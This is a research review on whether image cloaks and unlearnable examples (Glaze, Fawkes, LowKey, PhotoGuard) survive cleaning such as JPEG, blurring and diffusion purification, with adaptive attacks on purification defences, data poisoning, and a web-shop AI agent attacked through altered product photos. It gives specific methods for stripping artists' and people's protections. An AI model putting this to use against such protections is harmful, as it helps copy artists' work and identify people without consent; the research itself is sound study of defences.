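Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had invented this technique in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial objects that work in the physical world. They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and Gaussian noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also printed a plastic turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. In general, a wider range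 of transformations required a larger, more visible perturbation.

These two techniques defeated all of Guo and colleagues' treatments. Expectation over transformation defeated cropping, slope replacement defeated JPEG and colour reduction, and the two together defeated pixel dropping and quilting. Even with the strongest treatment, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered, and it gave the attacker's chosen label every time. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a broader attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran the broader attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten. PixelDefend used a generative model to move a picture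 towards a more probable one, much as diffusion purification does now, and its accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

Neither of the JPEG defences by Das and colleagues was among the nine. The SHIELD paper discusses the slope replacement as a possible attack but doesn't test it.

### Testing against an opponent who knows

Most early defences had been tested against attackers who did not know about them. Athalye and colleagues asked for adaptive tests, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the finished defence and designs the attack against it. They also pointed out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes expectation over transformation as a standard technique and the slope replacement as often effective against denoising steps.

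The slope replacement works less well against diffusion purification, such as the method of Nie and colleagues. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on unaltered pictures. Blurring and JPEG return nearly the same picture, but diffusion models make larger, structured changes, so a slope of 1 approximates them poorly. Exact gradients are possible in principle, but a diffusion model runs its network many times in a row, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory.

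Researchers have made some progress on that problem. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered the accuracy of Nie and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues objected that testers usually purified each altered picture only once. Purification is random, so an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly may succeed on a later try.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu addressed both problems in *DiffBreak* (2024, last revised February 2026). Their software stores the intermediate pictures and recomputes everything else one stage at a time, which gives exact gradients without the high memory use. They attacked 256 CIFAR-10 photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and purified each one ten times.

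| Attack on Nie and colleagues' method | Correct on all ten copies | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 91% |
| Slope replacement | 33% | 72% |
| Exact gradients | 17% | 39% |

Voting helps because a perturbation has to survive most of the random purifications, not just one. Kassis and colleagues then tried smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise covers less well. They capped the perceptual distance (LPIPS) at 0.05 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Accuracy by majority vote fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. They attribute this to the purifier being a neural network itself, which lets an attacker with exact gradients steer its output. They conclude that current diffusion purification is not a viable defence.

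Attacks of this kind can take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that cut a purifier's average accuracy from 70.7% to 19.9%, but it took two data-centre graphics cards two days, even though the purifier had only nine steps. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a newer purifier, reports an average accuracy of 66.23% under three kinds of attack, but it used approximate gradients. That figure may be lower with exact gradients, since switching to them lowered the majority-vote score by 33 points in the tests by Kassis and colleagues.

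Purification works much better against attackers who don't know about it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested an AI agent that chooses products on web-shop pages. The attackers visibly altered product photographs in ways designed to survive ordinary web processing, but did not know which cleaning method the agent would use. The agent kept 85% accuracy with a diffusion purifier, and at most 40% with JPEG compression, added noise or colour reduction at settings that harmed clean pages no more than the purifier did.

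### With cloaks, the cleaner moves last

All of the successful attacks depend on the classifier's owner fixing a cleaning method before the attacker computes a perturbation to get through it. An artist has to cloak an image before anyone chooses how to clean it, so the artist has to guess the cleaning step in advance to compute a perturbation that gets through it.

A cleaner does at least as well by choosing a cleaning method after the perturbation is fixed as by committing to one beforehand. Let H(δ, g) be the harm that remains when someone applies cleaning g to a picture with perturbation δ, including any harm from the cleaning itself. If the cleaner commits first, the result is the smallest value over g of the largest value of H over δ. If the perturbation comes first, it is the largest value over δ of the smallest value of H over g. The second number can never exceed the first, because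 a mimic who moves last can always use the cleaning that would have been best to commit to in advance, and may find one that works better on the particular cloak.

Lin and colleagues' JPEG tests suggest how much protection is lost when the attacker guesses the compression wrong. They computed perturbations for 126 photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255, and prepared some of them for mild to moderate compression. When they compressed the pictures more heavily than that, at three increasingly heavy settings, the model answered questions about the text with 60%, 67% and 77% accuracy. The defence therefore worked better the further the compression went beyond the range the attackers had prepared for. In a separate comparison at the middle setting, adding a perturbation prepared for a wider range that included this setting cut accuracy from 71% to 59%. An artist can widen the range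 too, but if the finding from 2017 carries over, the cloak will have to be more visible to work equally well.

Randomness in purification can hurt a classifier's owner, because an attacker can resubmit a picture until one purification fails, but it helps a mimic, who can purify a picture several times and keep the version that looks best. A mimic can also keep the method secret more easily. Athalye and colleagues noted that Guo and colleagues' quilting might have held up better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it worked, and Kassis and colleagues suggest keeping part of future purifiers' process private. That may be hard for a company that cleans pictures for a public classifier, but a mimic working at home has no reason to publish anything.

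This makes the early JPEG studies more relevant to cloaks than their failure as defences would suggest. The attacks in those studies did not account for cleaning, which was a serious flaw in a test of a defence, but the same is true of an artist's cloak that does not allow for cleaning. The percentages don't carry over, because a mimic trains a model on the cleaned pictures instead of using a trained model to label them. Even in those favourable tests, JPEG sometimes recovered little. At 10 levels, the network that Dziugaite and colleagues used still classified only 17% of the compressed photographs correctly, so being able to clean an image after the cloak is fixed does not guarantee that a particular cleaning method will work.

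It also gives the mimic no advantage if one cloak can withstand every cleaning that leaves the art usable. The turtle is the best evidence that a single perturbation can work under a wide range of conditions. However, its makers chose that range and did not have to hide the pattern from a human viewer.

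## Does cleaning restore classifiers and face recognition trained on cloaked photos?

In most tests on face photographs cloaked against recognition and on unlearnable examples, cleaning the images or changing the model restored most of the lost accuracy. The developers of the first face cloaks reported the opposite in 2020 and 2021, but they tested mainly simple transformations, and trainers can use other methods.

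### What the developers of face cloaks tested

Most large face recognisers do not retrain for each new person. A network trained on many thousands of faces turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person get similar lists. The operator stores the lists for labelled photographs, often copied from social media, and names a stranger by finding the closest stored list. A cloak shifts a person's stored lists, so that an ordinary photograph of that person no longer matches those lists.

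*Fawkes* (2020) tests its own cloaks by altering the training photographs and measuring how often the recogniser then fails on ordinary photographs of the cloaked person. It failed every time when the operator had rotated, shifted and zoomed the training photographs, and adding Gaussian noise made no real difference. Blurring left the failure rate above 98%, while JPEG compression lowered it. The operator in these tests could not tell which photographs had cloaks and so treated all of them. As a result, blurring cut accuracy on other people by up to 18%, and JPEG compression reduced that accuracy by more than it reduced the cloaks' protection.

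These tests assumed an operator who knew which network the cloak targeted. The developers called this the strongest possible assumption, but the cloak most easily fools a recogniser built on that same network. When the operator used a different network that had been trained for a long time on adversarial examples, the recogniser's failure rate fell to 64%. A more visible cloak could raise it back to 100%.

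Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, prepared for cleaning in advance. Their program moves a photograph's list of numbers away from the original in four networks at once, and it does so for a blurred copy of the photograph as well as the sharp one. This pushes the cloak into smoother, coarser patterns. They then blurred photographs before recognition and counted how often eight recognisers named the right person:

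| Photographs, all blurred | Right person named |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 84–90% |
| Cloak computed without the blurred copy | 13–23% |
| Cloak computed with the blurred copy | 0–1% |

JPEG compression barely helped the operator either. It raised the share of LowKey users that Microsoft's face service recognised from 0.1% to 0.2%. Amazon's service had the right person among its 50 closest matches 3.8% of the time, up from 2.4%, compared with about 95% for people without cloaks.

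The designers chose both the cloak and the blur, so the blur test shows how well a cloak withstands an operation its designers expected. Photograph size also mattered. On full-size photographs, even with LowKey's strongest setting and no cleaning, Amazon's service found the right person among its top 50 matches in 32.5% of cases. Cherepanova and colleagues also tested Fawkes at its highest setting, and Amazon's top match was right for 77.5% of photographs of Fawkes users. Fawkes's developers had reported complete protection against the same service with their stronger cloaks, but that test used 82 photographs of one co-author.

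### Trainers who leave the photographs alone

An operator can also study the cloaking tool and adapt the recogniser to it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. The researchers cloaked all of one person's training photographs at a time, using Fawkes or LowKey at full strength, and averaged the results over 20 people. A standard recogniser misidentified 55% to 77% of the cloaked people's uncloaked photographs, compared with 8% for people who had no cloaked photographs in the training set.

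Anyone could use Fawkes and LowKey, so the trainer in this experiment ran public photographs of 265 other people through them, then taught the network to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions of each face the same name. Afterwards, the network made no more errors on people who used cloaks than on the average person, even though the trainer had not altered their cloaked photographs.

Pairs like these can also train a detector. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built one that detected 99.8% of cloaked photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. This weakens the Fawkes result on blurring and JPEG, because an operator with such a detector could clean only the cloaked photographs and leave the rest unchanged.

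A trainer who knows nothing about the cloaks can wait for a better network. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, caused many errors only in the network its developers computed it against. An update in April 2021 fooled its new target network completely and several older networks fairly well, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out in March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace but largely failed against a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. That recogniser made errors on 16% of LowKey users' photographs and about 8% of photographs overall.

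The trainer has the advantage of moving last here too, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that time adds to it. A cloak has to fool every recogniser built while the face stays recognisable, which can be ten years or more, whereas a new recogniser only has to resist the cloaks already in circulation. Better cloaks don't protect old photographs, which the trainer can keep using while ignoring new ones. In one test, a person cloaked half of their photographs with the original Fawkes and half with the update. The recogniser made errors on only 6% of that person's photographs, although the update alone had fooled it every time.

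For this reason Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the idea of an arms race between cloaks and recognisers and recommend legislation instead. They add that many people already have uncloaked photographs online. In their tests, a single uncloaked photograph greatly weakened the cloaks. A trainer could also collect only pictures from before the first cloaking tools came out.

The logic holds as long as new networks keep resisting old cloaks, and the evidence for that was good but not perfect. The researchers altered ordinary ImageNet photographs to fool four networks from around 2015, then tested later networks on them. A network from December 2015 labelled 8% correctly, and the best one from 2020 labelled 57% correctly, compared with 83% of unaltered pictures. Progress was uneven, with one 2019 network at only 26%. CLIP lost most of its resistance when they trained it further on faces, but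 they recovered much of it by blending the new weights with the old ones. Waiting may therefore not work with every new model, but the trainer needs only one that resists the cloaks.

### Training sets that teach a classifier nothing

Unlearnable examples protect whole sets of pictures. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did the reverse of what a denoiser cloak does: they made the training error smaller. A classifier learns by correcting its errors, so a picture on which it makes almost no error teaches it almost nothing. Their program works like this:

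1. Train a stand-in classifier for a few steps on the altered pictures.
2. Change the pixels of each picture in the direction that lowers the classifier's error on the correct label, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Repeat both steps until the classifier gets nearly every altered picture right.

In symbols, the program looks for

the minimum over θ of the average, over all pictures x with labels y, of the minimum over δ of error(f(x + δ), y),

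where θ stands for the weights of the classifier f and δ for the change to each picture. An ordinary adversarial attack would have a maximum in place of the second minimum.

A standard network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 95% of normal test images correctly. When trained on the altered version, it classified only 20% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 96% to 8%.

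*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) offers an explanation that also covers other alterations of this kind. The changes are almost linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel changes is nearly enough to tell the classes apart. A network learns this easy clue instead of what a dog or a ship looks like. Normal pictures don't contain the clue, so the network fails on them. To check this, the researchers made simple synthetic patterns with the same property, without optimising them against any network, and these worked as well as the optimised changes. The patterns took a few seconds to make for ImageNet, while earlier methods needed dozens of hours.

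If this explanation is right, a trainer can get the network to learn from the subject again by spoiling the clue, without restoring the original pictures.

The trainer can also do without the altered pictures if there are enough unaltered ones. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on the whole set reached 87% accuracy, compared with 84% for one trained on only the unaltered 20%. The altered pictures therefore added very little, as intended. The method was better at hiding a whole category. When only the bird pictures were altered, the model mislabelled almost all unaltered bird pictures in one version of the test but still recognised the other classes.

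The method suits face recognition because each person is a category. Huang and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 of 10,575 people, and the model then recognised 16% of those people's normal photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) lowered this to 8%, with the same limit on the size of the changes, by altering each person's photographs so that a network would assign them to a chosen wrong class. But Huang and colleagues' model was still good at judging whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs. Large recognisers also work by comparison, so the 16% probably overstates how well the changes would protect someone from them.

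### Which operations remove the clue

Huang and colleagues found that common training-time variations, such as cutting out or mixing parts of pictures, brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back to 58.5% at most. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures altered to fool it, reached 79%. Two years later, *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) did slightly better with two much simpler tools, JPEG and conversion to greyscale, which restored accuracy to 81.73% on average across 12 kinds of alteration. Greyscale worked on broad patterns of colour because it removes the colour. JPEG worked on fine patterns, as expected, since it rounds fine detail more coarsely.

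Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, then tried diffusion purification. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 also includes what each treatment does to unaltered pictures. The figures are the percentage of normal test pictures that the trained network labelled correctly:

| Training pictures | Not cleaned | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.5 | 92.9 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
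| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | 24.9 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Error-minimising, hardened against adversarial training | 20.5 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial examples as training data | 7.9 | 9.6 | 83.4 | 90.7 |
| Noise from a trained network (DeepConfuse) | 15.8 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| Neural tangent attack (NTGA) | 11.5 | 63.2 | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| Autoregressive noise | 12.1 | 35.9 | 85.0 | 91.6 |
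| Synthetic shortcuts | 10.8 | 57.1 | 69.0 | 85.7 |

JPEG compression alone reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures to 85.0%, so that is roughly the most it could restore. For five of the seven alterations, it came within about two points of that. Almost all of the remaining loss in those cases comes from compressing pictures only 32 pixels wide, rather than from the alteration. The synthetic shortcuts survived best, with a gap of 16 points.

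Converting images to greyscale takes almost no compute and completely undoes Huang and colleagues' method, but it doesn't help against adversarial examples. A trainer who doesn't know which alteration someone has used can try both treatments and keep the one that scores better on a few unaltered photos. Diffusion purification removes the need to choose, since it brought accuracy to at least 85.7% on every version.

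Blurring did much worse. A Gaussian blur kept accuracy at 94.3% with unaltered pictures but left all seven alterations about as strong as before. A median filter lowered accuracy with unaltered pictures by nearly nine points and helped much only against the adversarial examples, where accuracy rose to 57%. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider noise without reconstruction ineffective or harmful. With reconstruction, a moderate amount of noise worked best.

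Purification worked less consistently on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, training on unaltered images gave 80% accuracy. Purification raised accuracy from 2% to 73% for the error-minimising method and from 9% to 77% for adversarial examples, but only from 13% to 40% for the hardened error-minimising version and from 43% to 60% for synthetic shortcuts. The neural tangent attack had barely reduced accuracy, and purification lowered it further, from 75% to 71%.

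The purifier doesn't need to be trained on the same kind of picture it cleans. When Dolatabadi and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than three points. They repeated the face test with 50 protected people, a budget of 16/255 and a diffusion model trained on a different face dataset. Recognition recovered for three of the four alterations. The exception was again the synthetic shortcuts, which at this budget left visible patches on the photographs.

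Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that larger alterations need more noise before reconstruction. They conclude that invisible protection is probably impossible, but their theorem doesn't show that every small alteration loses its effect on training. It only gives an amount of noise that is enough to keep the cleaned picture within a certain distance of the original.

### Cloaks from 2025 and 2026

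Some newer work assumes that the trainer will process the pictures. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) lists a method for shielding unlearnable examples against training-time variations, as well as versions for music, text and medical images. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) studies a related kind of tampering, in which an attacker hides a pattern in training pictures so that the model later gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. Invisible patterns generally failed after lossy compression unless the attacker had designed them for it, and even then their success depended on how heavily the pictures were compressed a second time.

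The most relevant recent test concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attacker who collects someone's photographs, writes captions that include the person's name, and fine-tunes such a model on them so that it can name the person in new photographs. The paper's cloak, with a budget of 8/255, pushes the network's representation of each photograph towards the exact opposite of the original. Miao and colleagues computed the cloak to work on average across random blurring, noise, resizing, cropping and covering of small areas, but did not include JPEG or diffusion purification.

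The simplest of their seven test scenarios used photographs of ten people on their own. These are the results when the fine-tuned model received ordinary requests to describe a picture:

| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Person correctly identified |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 94% |
| Cloaked | 2% |
| Cloaked, then resized | 3% |
| Cloaked, then Gaussian noise (lighter / heavier) | 20% / 15% |
| Cloaked, then JPEG (lighter / heavier) | 17% / 24% |
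| Cloaked, then diffusion purification (lighter / heavier) | 28% / 22% |
| Cloaked, then blurred (lighter / heavier) | 15% / 32% |

JPEG left most of the protection in place. The lighter diffusion purification removed somewhat more in all seven scenarios, but it beat heavier JPEG by only about two to five points. No method brought the attacker close to 94%, which is a much better outcome for the owner than the earlier results on classifiers.

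But the table doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the cloak. Miao and colleagues give no figures for uncloaked photographs cleaned in the same way, so some of the loss may be damage from the cleaning. They suspect this of the heavier purification, which recovered less than the lighter one. The blur figure may be too high, because after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat names from its training captions whatever the picture showed, and some of those answers would be right by chance.

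The owner also had an advantage because Miao and colleagues computed the cloak against the same model that the attacker fine-tuned. They tried two other models but made a separate cloak for each, so they didn't test what happens if the attacker switches to a newer model, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found very effective. Uncloaked photographs helped the attacker. With 80% of the photographs cloaked, the model still identified the person about half the time.

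### Why a label is easier to rescue than a generated picture

A face recogniser only has to place a photograph closer to the right person than to anyone else. It can still find the right match when cleaning removes only part of the cloak's shift, as long as the remaining shift is too small to change which stored photograph is closest. An image generator learns from whatever shift remains, and even a small one may change the look of its images.

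Damage from cleaning also matters less when training a classifier than when training an image generator. A dog is still recognizable in a compressed picture, and the JPEG column above shows that a classifier can learn to recognize dogs from badly degraded pictures. Somebody copying a painter's style wants the brushwork and texture, which are among the first things that compression and blurring remove. A generator trained on damaged pictures may also learn to reproduce the damage.

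The trainer of a recogniser also has the correct label. A cloaked photograph of Alice is still labelled "Alice", so the trainer can teach the network to treat cloaked and uncloaked versions alike. A generator has no such separate label, because it trains to reproduce the picture's latent, which the cloak has already changed. A mimic could try to retrain the encoder to resist cloaks, a countermeasure to Glaze that Shan and colleagues tested, but the generator would still have to produce a convincing picture afterwards.

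The amount of data differs too. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so a classifier can learn what they have in common even if cleaning has spoiled each one a little differently. Someone mimicking an artist's style may have only 20 artworks. The two cases overlap, though. Nightshade, a later tool from the Glaze team, tries to make a generator draw the wrong kind of object, which a viewer can check almost as easily as a label.

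A mimic can see which imitations are good and throw the others away, but the operator of an unreliable recogniser can't tell which of its answers are right.

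## Does cleaning cost a mimic as much quality as it removes protection?

In the 2023 paper that introduced Glaze, Shan and colleagues argued that light cleaning leaves the cloak working, while cleaning strong enough to weaken the cloak also ruins the art that the mimic wants to copy. This is because a model trained on noisy or heavily compressed pictures learns to reproduce the noise or compression damage. When the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to cloaked art, the quality of the imitations fell at least as fast as the cloak weakened.

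The argument assumes that a mimic needs good pictures and cannot repair the damage that cleaning does. It also assumes that whatever remains of the cloak will still show in the imitations. Shan and colleagues expect this because a generator's output, unlike a face recogniser's answer, is continuous and changes a little with every small shift. They think even a small shift often produces an incoherent blend, such as Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes in a realist portrait.

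One of their tests supports the idea that small shifts matter. When only a quarter of the mimic's training art was cloaked, 87.2% of the artists who judged the imitations still rated the protection successful. But continuity also implies that a small enough shift changes the picture too little for anyone to notice. When Shan and colleagues adapted Fawkes to the same encoder and the same visible change, only 41% of artists rated the protection successful. On faces, Van Le and colleagues found that cloaking one training photograph in four made almost no difference.

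### How artists judged imitations of cleaned art

Shan and colleagues showed each artist four imitations and four real works by the imitated painter, then asked how successful the protection had been on a five-point scale. The protection success rate is the share of artists who answered "successful" or "very successful", and at least ten artists judged each case. The cleaning tests covered 13 painters, four working today and nine historical, with a perceptual budget of 0.05. The mimic knew how Glaze worked and had the encoder that Glaze used to compute the cloaks.

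| What the mimic did | Protection success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained on uncloaked art | about 4.6% |
| Trained on cloaked art without cleaning | about 93% |
| Added noise or JPEG compression before training | above 87.4% |
| Did the same, then denoised or upscaled the imitations | above 85.3% |
| Retrained the encoder to resist cloaks | above 88.7% |

For the fourth row, they took imitations from a model trained on very noisy art and ran them through a neural denoiser trained to remove Gaussian noise. The denoiser removed much of the noise but left flaws, especially in complicated areas such as faces. A diffusion-based upscaler gave similar results on imitations from a model trained on compressed art.

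The last row adapts the method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used to make face recognisers resist cloaks. Shan and colleagues cloaked a large number of artworks and trained the encoder E to minimise

‖E(cloaked picture) − E(original picture)‖²,

so that both versions would get the same latent. The encoder could have met this goal by returning zeros for every picture, so they also kept training it to allow accurate reconstruction. The retraining changed the latents so much that the decoder and the generator needed further training too. As it went on, the protection success rate first fell and then rose again. The cloak's target style had less influence on the imitations, but the imitations themselves got worse. A second version, which trained a new encoder to ignore cloaks while keeping the original latents, also failed.

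### Spoiled pictures count as protected pictures

Shan and colleagues state that artists considered the protection successful when the imitations were of poor quality. The success rate therefore cannot distinguish a cloak that survived compression from one that disappeared along with the brushwork. Both outcomes may protect a painter equally well at the time. But a mimic needs a stronger cleaning method if the cloak survived, while a gentler method or a repair step may be enough if the cleaning caused the poor quality.

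The robust-training result mixes the two effects. The encoder was becoming more resistant to cloaks throughout, so damage from retraining, rather than a stronger cloak, can explain why the rate rose again. The same weakness probably explains why nearly a third of artists saw protection in DALL·E-mega's imitations of uncloaked art.

A simple control to separate the damage done by cleaning from the protection left by the cloak would be to apply the same noise or compression to uncloaked art, train a model on it, and ask artists to rate the output. The 4.6% in the table can't serve as this control because it comes from models trained on untouched pictures. If models trained on compressed, uncloaked art also scored near 87%, compression alone would account for the whole result.

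Later that year, other researchers published IMPRESS, a method for cleaning Glaze-cloaked art. It relies on the observation that a cloaked picture changes more than an uncloaked one when it passes through an encoder and decoder, and it adjusts the picture until the change is small. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) ran it on uncloaked art and got much blurrier pictures with texture missing. Imitations of two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, also had many flaws when the models had trained on cloaked art cleaned with IMPRESS. The evidence is example pictures without ratings, but it does show that IMPRESS lowers picture quality even when there is no cloak to remove.

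The same response criticises a measure with the opposite weakness, in which some researchers use CLIP to check whether an imitation belongs to the right genre. A very bad cubist painting still counts as cubism, so this measure can make cleaning look successful even when the resulting picture is poor. The Glaze team stopped using it in October 2023.

Hönig and colleagues asked about style and quality separately and got very similar answers to both questions. Kang and colleagues use separate automatic scores, but their raters' thresholds combine lost style and distortion. Automatic style scores can also disagree. With one cloaking recipe for all artworks and an average LPIPS of 0.20, 34.5% of artworks fell short of the stricter threshold on one style score and 11.6% on another.

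Hönig and colleagues also used Glaze's figures to calculate how often, at most, raters in their side-by-side comparisons should prefer an imitation made from cloaked art to one made from uncloaked art. A rater should do so only if the cloaked imitation succeeded or the uncloaked one failed. In Glaze's original results, the chances of these were about 6% and 4%, so the preference rate should be at most 10%. The same reasoning applied to the lowest rate in the table gives a ceiling of about 19%, since at most 14.7% of artists thought the protection had failed after repair and about 4.6% thought the uncloaked imitations had failed. In Hönig and colleagues' own test, Noisy Upscaling reached a median of more than 40%, well above that ceiling, although the raters were not artists.

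### Repairing the pictures before training

In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues tested a mimic who trained on damaged art and then tried to repair the imitations. Hönig and colleagues say the upscaling was applied to the training images, but the Glaze paper refers to upscaling the "mimicked images", meaning the model's output.

It matters a great deal whether the mimic denoises before or after training. A model trained on noisy art has no clean brushwork to learn from, so a denoiser applied to its output has to estimate the brushwork in every new picture. The noise in that output comes from the generator, so it also probably differs from the plain Gaussian noise the denoiser was trained to remove. If the mimic denoises the training images instead, the model never learns the noise. Some of the restored detail will be wrong, but the model can learn a style from detail that only resembles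 the artist's.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) gives some evidence that cleaning the training images can work. The method passes cloaked pictures through an image-editing model before DreamBooth training. Cloaks had severely reduced the quality of the generated pictures, and cleaning restored it almost to the level of training on uncloaked pictures. The study also tests imitations of three artists, but it judges their style with CLIP's genre labels, so that part has the weakness the Glaze team described.

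### Milder compression

Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, object that Glaze's JPEG tests used only three quality settings, all between 20 and 10. Compression that heavy can spoil a picture so badly that its style seems lost even without a cloak. They think researchers should test the range from 95 to 65.

The arithmetic of JPEG rounding shows why the range matters. Suppose that part of an artist's brush texture gives a coefficient of 18 in one mid-scale wave pattern, and that a cloak adds 8 to it. With the example step sizes from the JPEG standard, the two versions come out as follows:

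| JPEG quality | Step | Original (18) becomes | Cloaked (26) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| 85 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 65 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 145 | 0 | 0 |

The cloak survives at the two highest quality settings. At 65 it disappears but the texture stays, and at 20 and 10 both are gone. Testing only at 20 and 10 would therefore suggest that the mimic cannot remove the cloak without losing the texture. The result at 65 depends on the original coefficient, though. If it were 24, the uncloaked and cloaked versions would become 20 and 40, and compression would have enlarged the cloak.

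Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested milder JPEG compression on PhotoGuard, a tool that cloaks photographs against AI editing. One of its modes pushes a photograph's latent towards that of a plain grey image, and the other targets the whole editing process. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit a photograph of a dog on grass to show the dog in heavy rain and mud. With the cloak, the edited picture no longer showed the same dog, and a front paw seemed to merge into foam. After JPEG compression at quality 65, the edit kept the dog and looked like an edit of the uncloaked photograph, with more noticeable rain. The grey-image cloak stopped working between quality 95 and 85, and the other mode between 85 and 75.

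Other simple changes did much less. Gaussian blurring, rotating and flipping the photograph all left the protection working. With a strong median filter, the dog seemed to start reappearing. Blurring should have helped if the cloak consisted mainly of fine detail, but it also removed much of the photograph's content, so the researchers could not tell which parts of the cloak mattered.

The experiment shows that fairly light compression can disable a cloak aimed at the encoder. It is weaker evidence about copying a style, because the editor starts from one photograph and doesn't learn from a set of compressed ones, and because the results are a few example pictures with no ratings.

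In *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025) tested mild processing on images cloaked with Glaze 2.1 at its strongest setting. They used JPEG quality 80, which matched what they had measured on Instagram. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20 works each by Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha. Ninety people, who were not required to know about art, looked at nine real works by each artist, then picked every generated picture they thought represented the style well.

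| Training art | Generated pictures chosen |
|---|---|
| Uncloaked | 57.4% |
| Cloaked | 26.5% |
| Cloaked, then JPEG | 45.5% |
| Cloaked, then shrunk | 42.8% |
| Cloaked, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% |

JPEG recovered about three fifths of the loss caused by the cloak, with no repair step. If quality had fallen as fast as protection, the figure would have stayed close to 26.5%. For Van Gogh, people chose the JPEG model's pictures more often than the uncloaked model's (68.5% against 54.4%). Damage remained, however. Visible flaws were the most common reason people rejected pictures from every model, and people also rejected many of the JPEG model's pictures for errors such as distorted anatomy.

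These figures probably overstate how well mimicry usually works. When a model's output was uneven, Nasyrov and colleagues generated up to 25 pictures for each prompt and chose the best three by hand. A real mimic would do the same, but the results then show a model's best pictures rather than its usual ones. Shan and colleagues had found that picking from many attempts did not help a mimic who left the cloaks alone. At least one of 100 imitations fell into the right genre in only 4.3% of their cases, and more than 94% of artists still rated the protection successful. Picking may help more after cleaning, when good pictures are less rare. The four artists are also famous, and the Glaze project warns that its tool works less well for styles that the base model has already learned.

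Mild compression doesn't weaken every cloak. Van Le and colleagues compressed face photographs carrying their own cloak, and at quality 50 and above the generated pictures still had significant flaws. At quality 30 most of the cloak's effect was gone, but the poor training photographs still degraded the output considerably. Shan and colleagues would predict this result, and it comes from a separate team testing a different cloak. That cloak was fairly visible, so compression had to remove more of it before it stopped working.

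The Glaze project makes a much broader claim on its website. After a list that includes taking screenshots, resizing, compressing, smoothing and adding noise, it says, "None of those things break Glaze". It explains that Glaze is something like an extra dimension that AI models can see and people cannot, as with ultraviolet light, rather than a hidden message in the pixels. The results of Nasyrov and colleagues contradict the claim for compression, resizing and smoothing, unless "break" means removing all of the protection. They tested version 2.1, which the project credits with changes to resist a new attack. Their results probably also apply to the current version, 2.2, which adds support for newer graphics cards.

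### What would have to hold for every kind of cleaning

Let H(δ, g) again be the harm that cloak δ and cleaning g leave between them. The argument covers every kind of cleaning only if

the smallest value of H(δ, g), over all possible cleanings g, is at least h,

where h is the amount of harm that makes the mimic give up. Each cleaning method that fails shows that H is large for that method. It puts no lower limit on the smallest value, because another method may do better. The tests with noise and JPEG therefore support the argument only for those methods at those settings, and a single method with a low cost is enough to refute the general version.

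The smallest value can be high only if the cloak and the style share detail so closely that no process can remove one and keep the other, and if the style's detail cannot be restored afterwards. The Glaze team made a version of this argument in a 2024 note on the Glaze website about Noisy Upscaling. They compare the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a diffusion model fill the holes. They say that removing more of the cloak also removes more of the artist's own detail, and that faces, textured art and high-contrast art suffer most.

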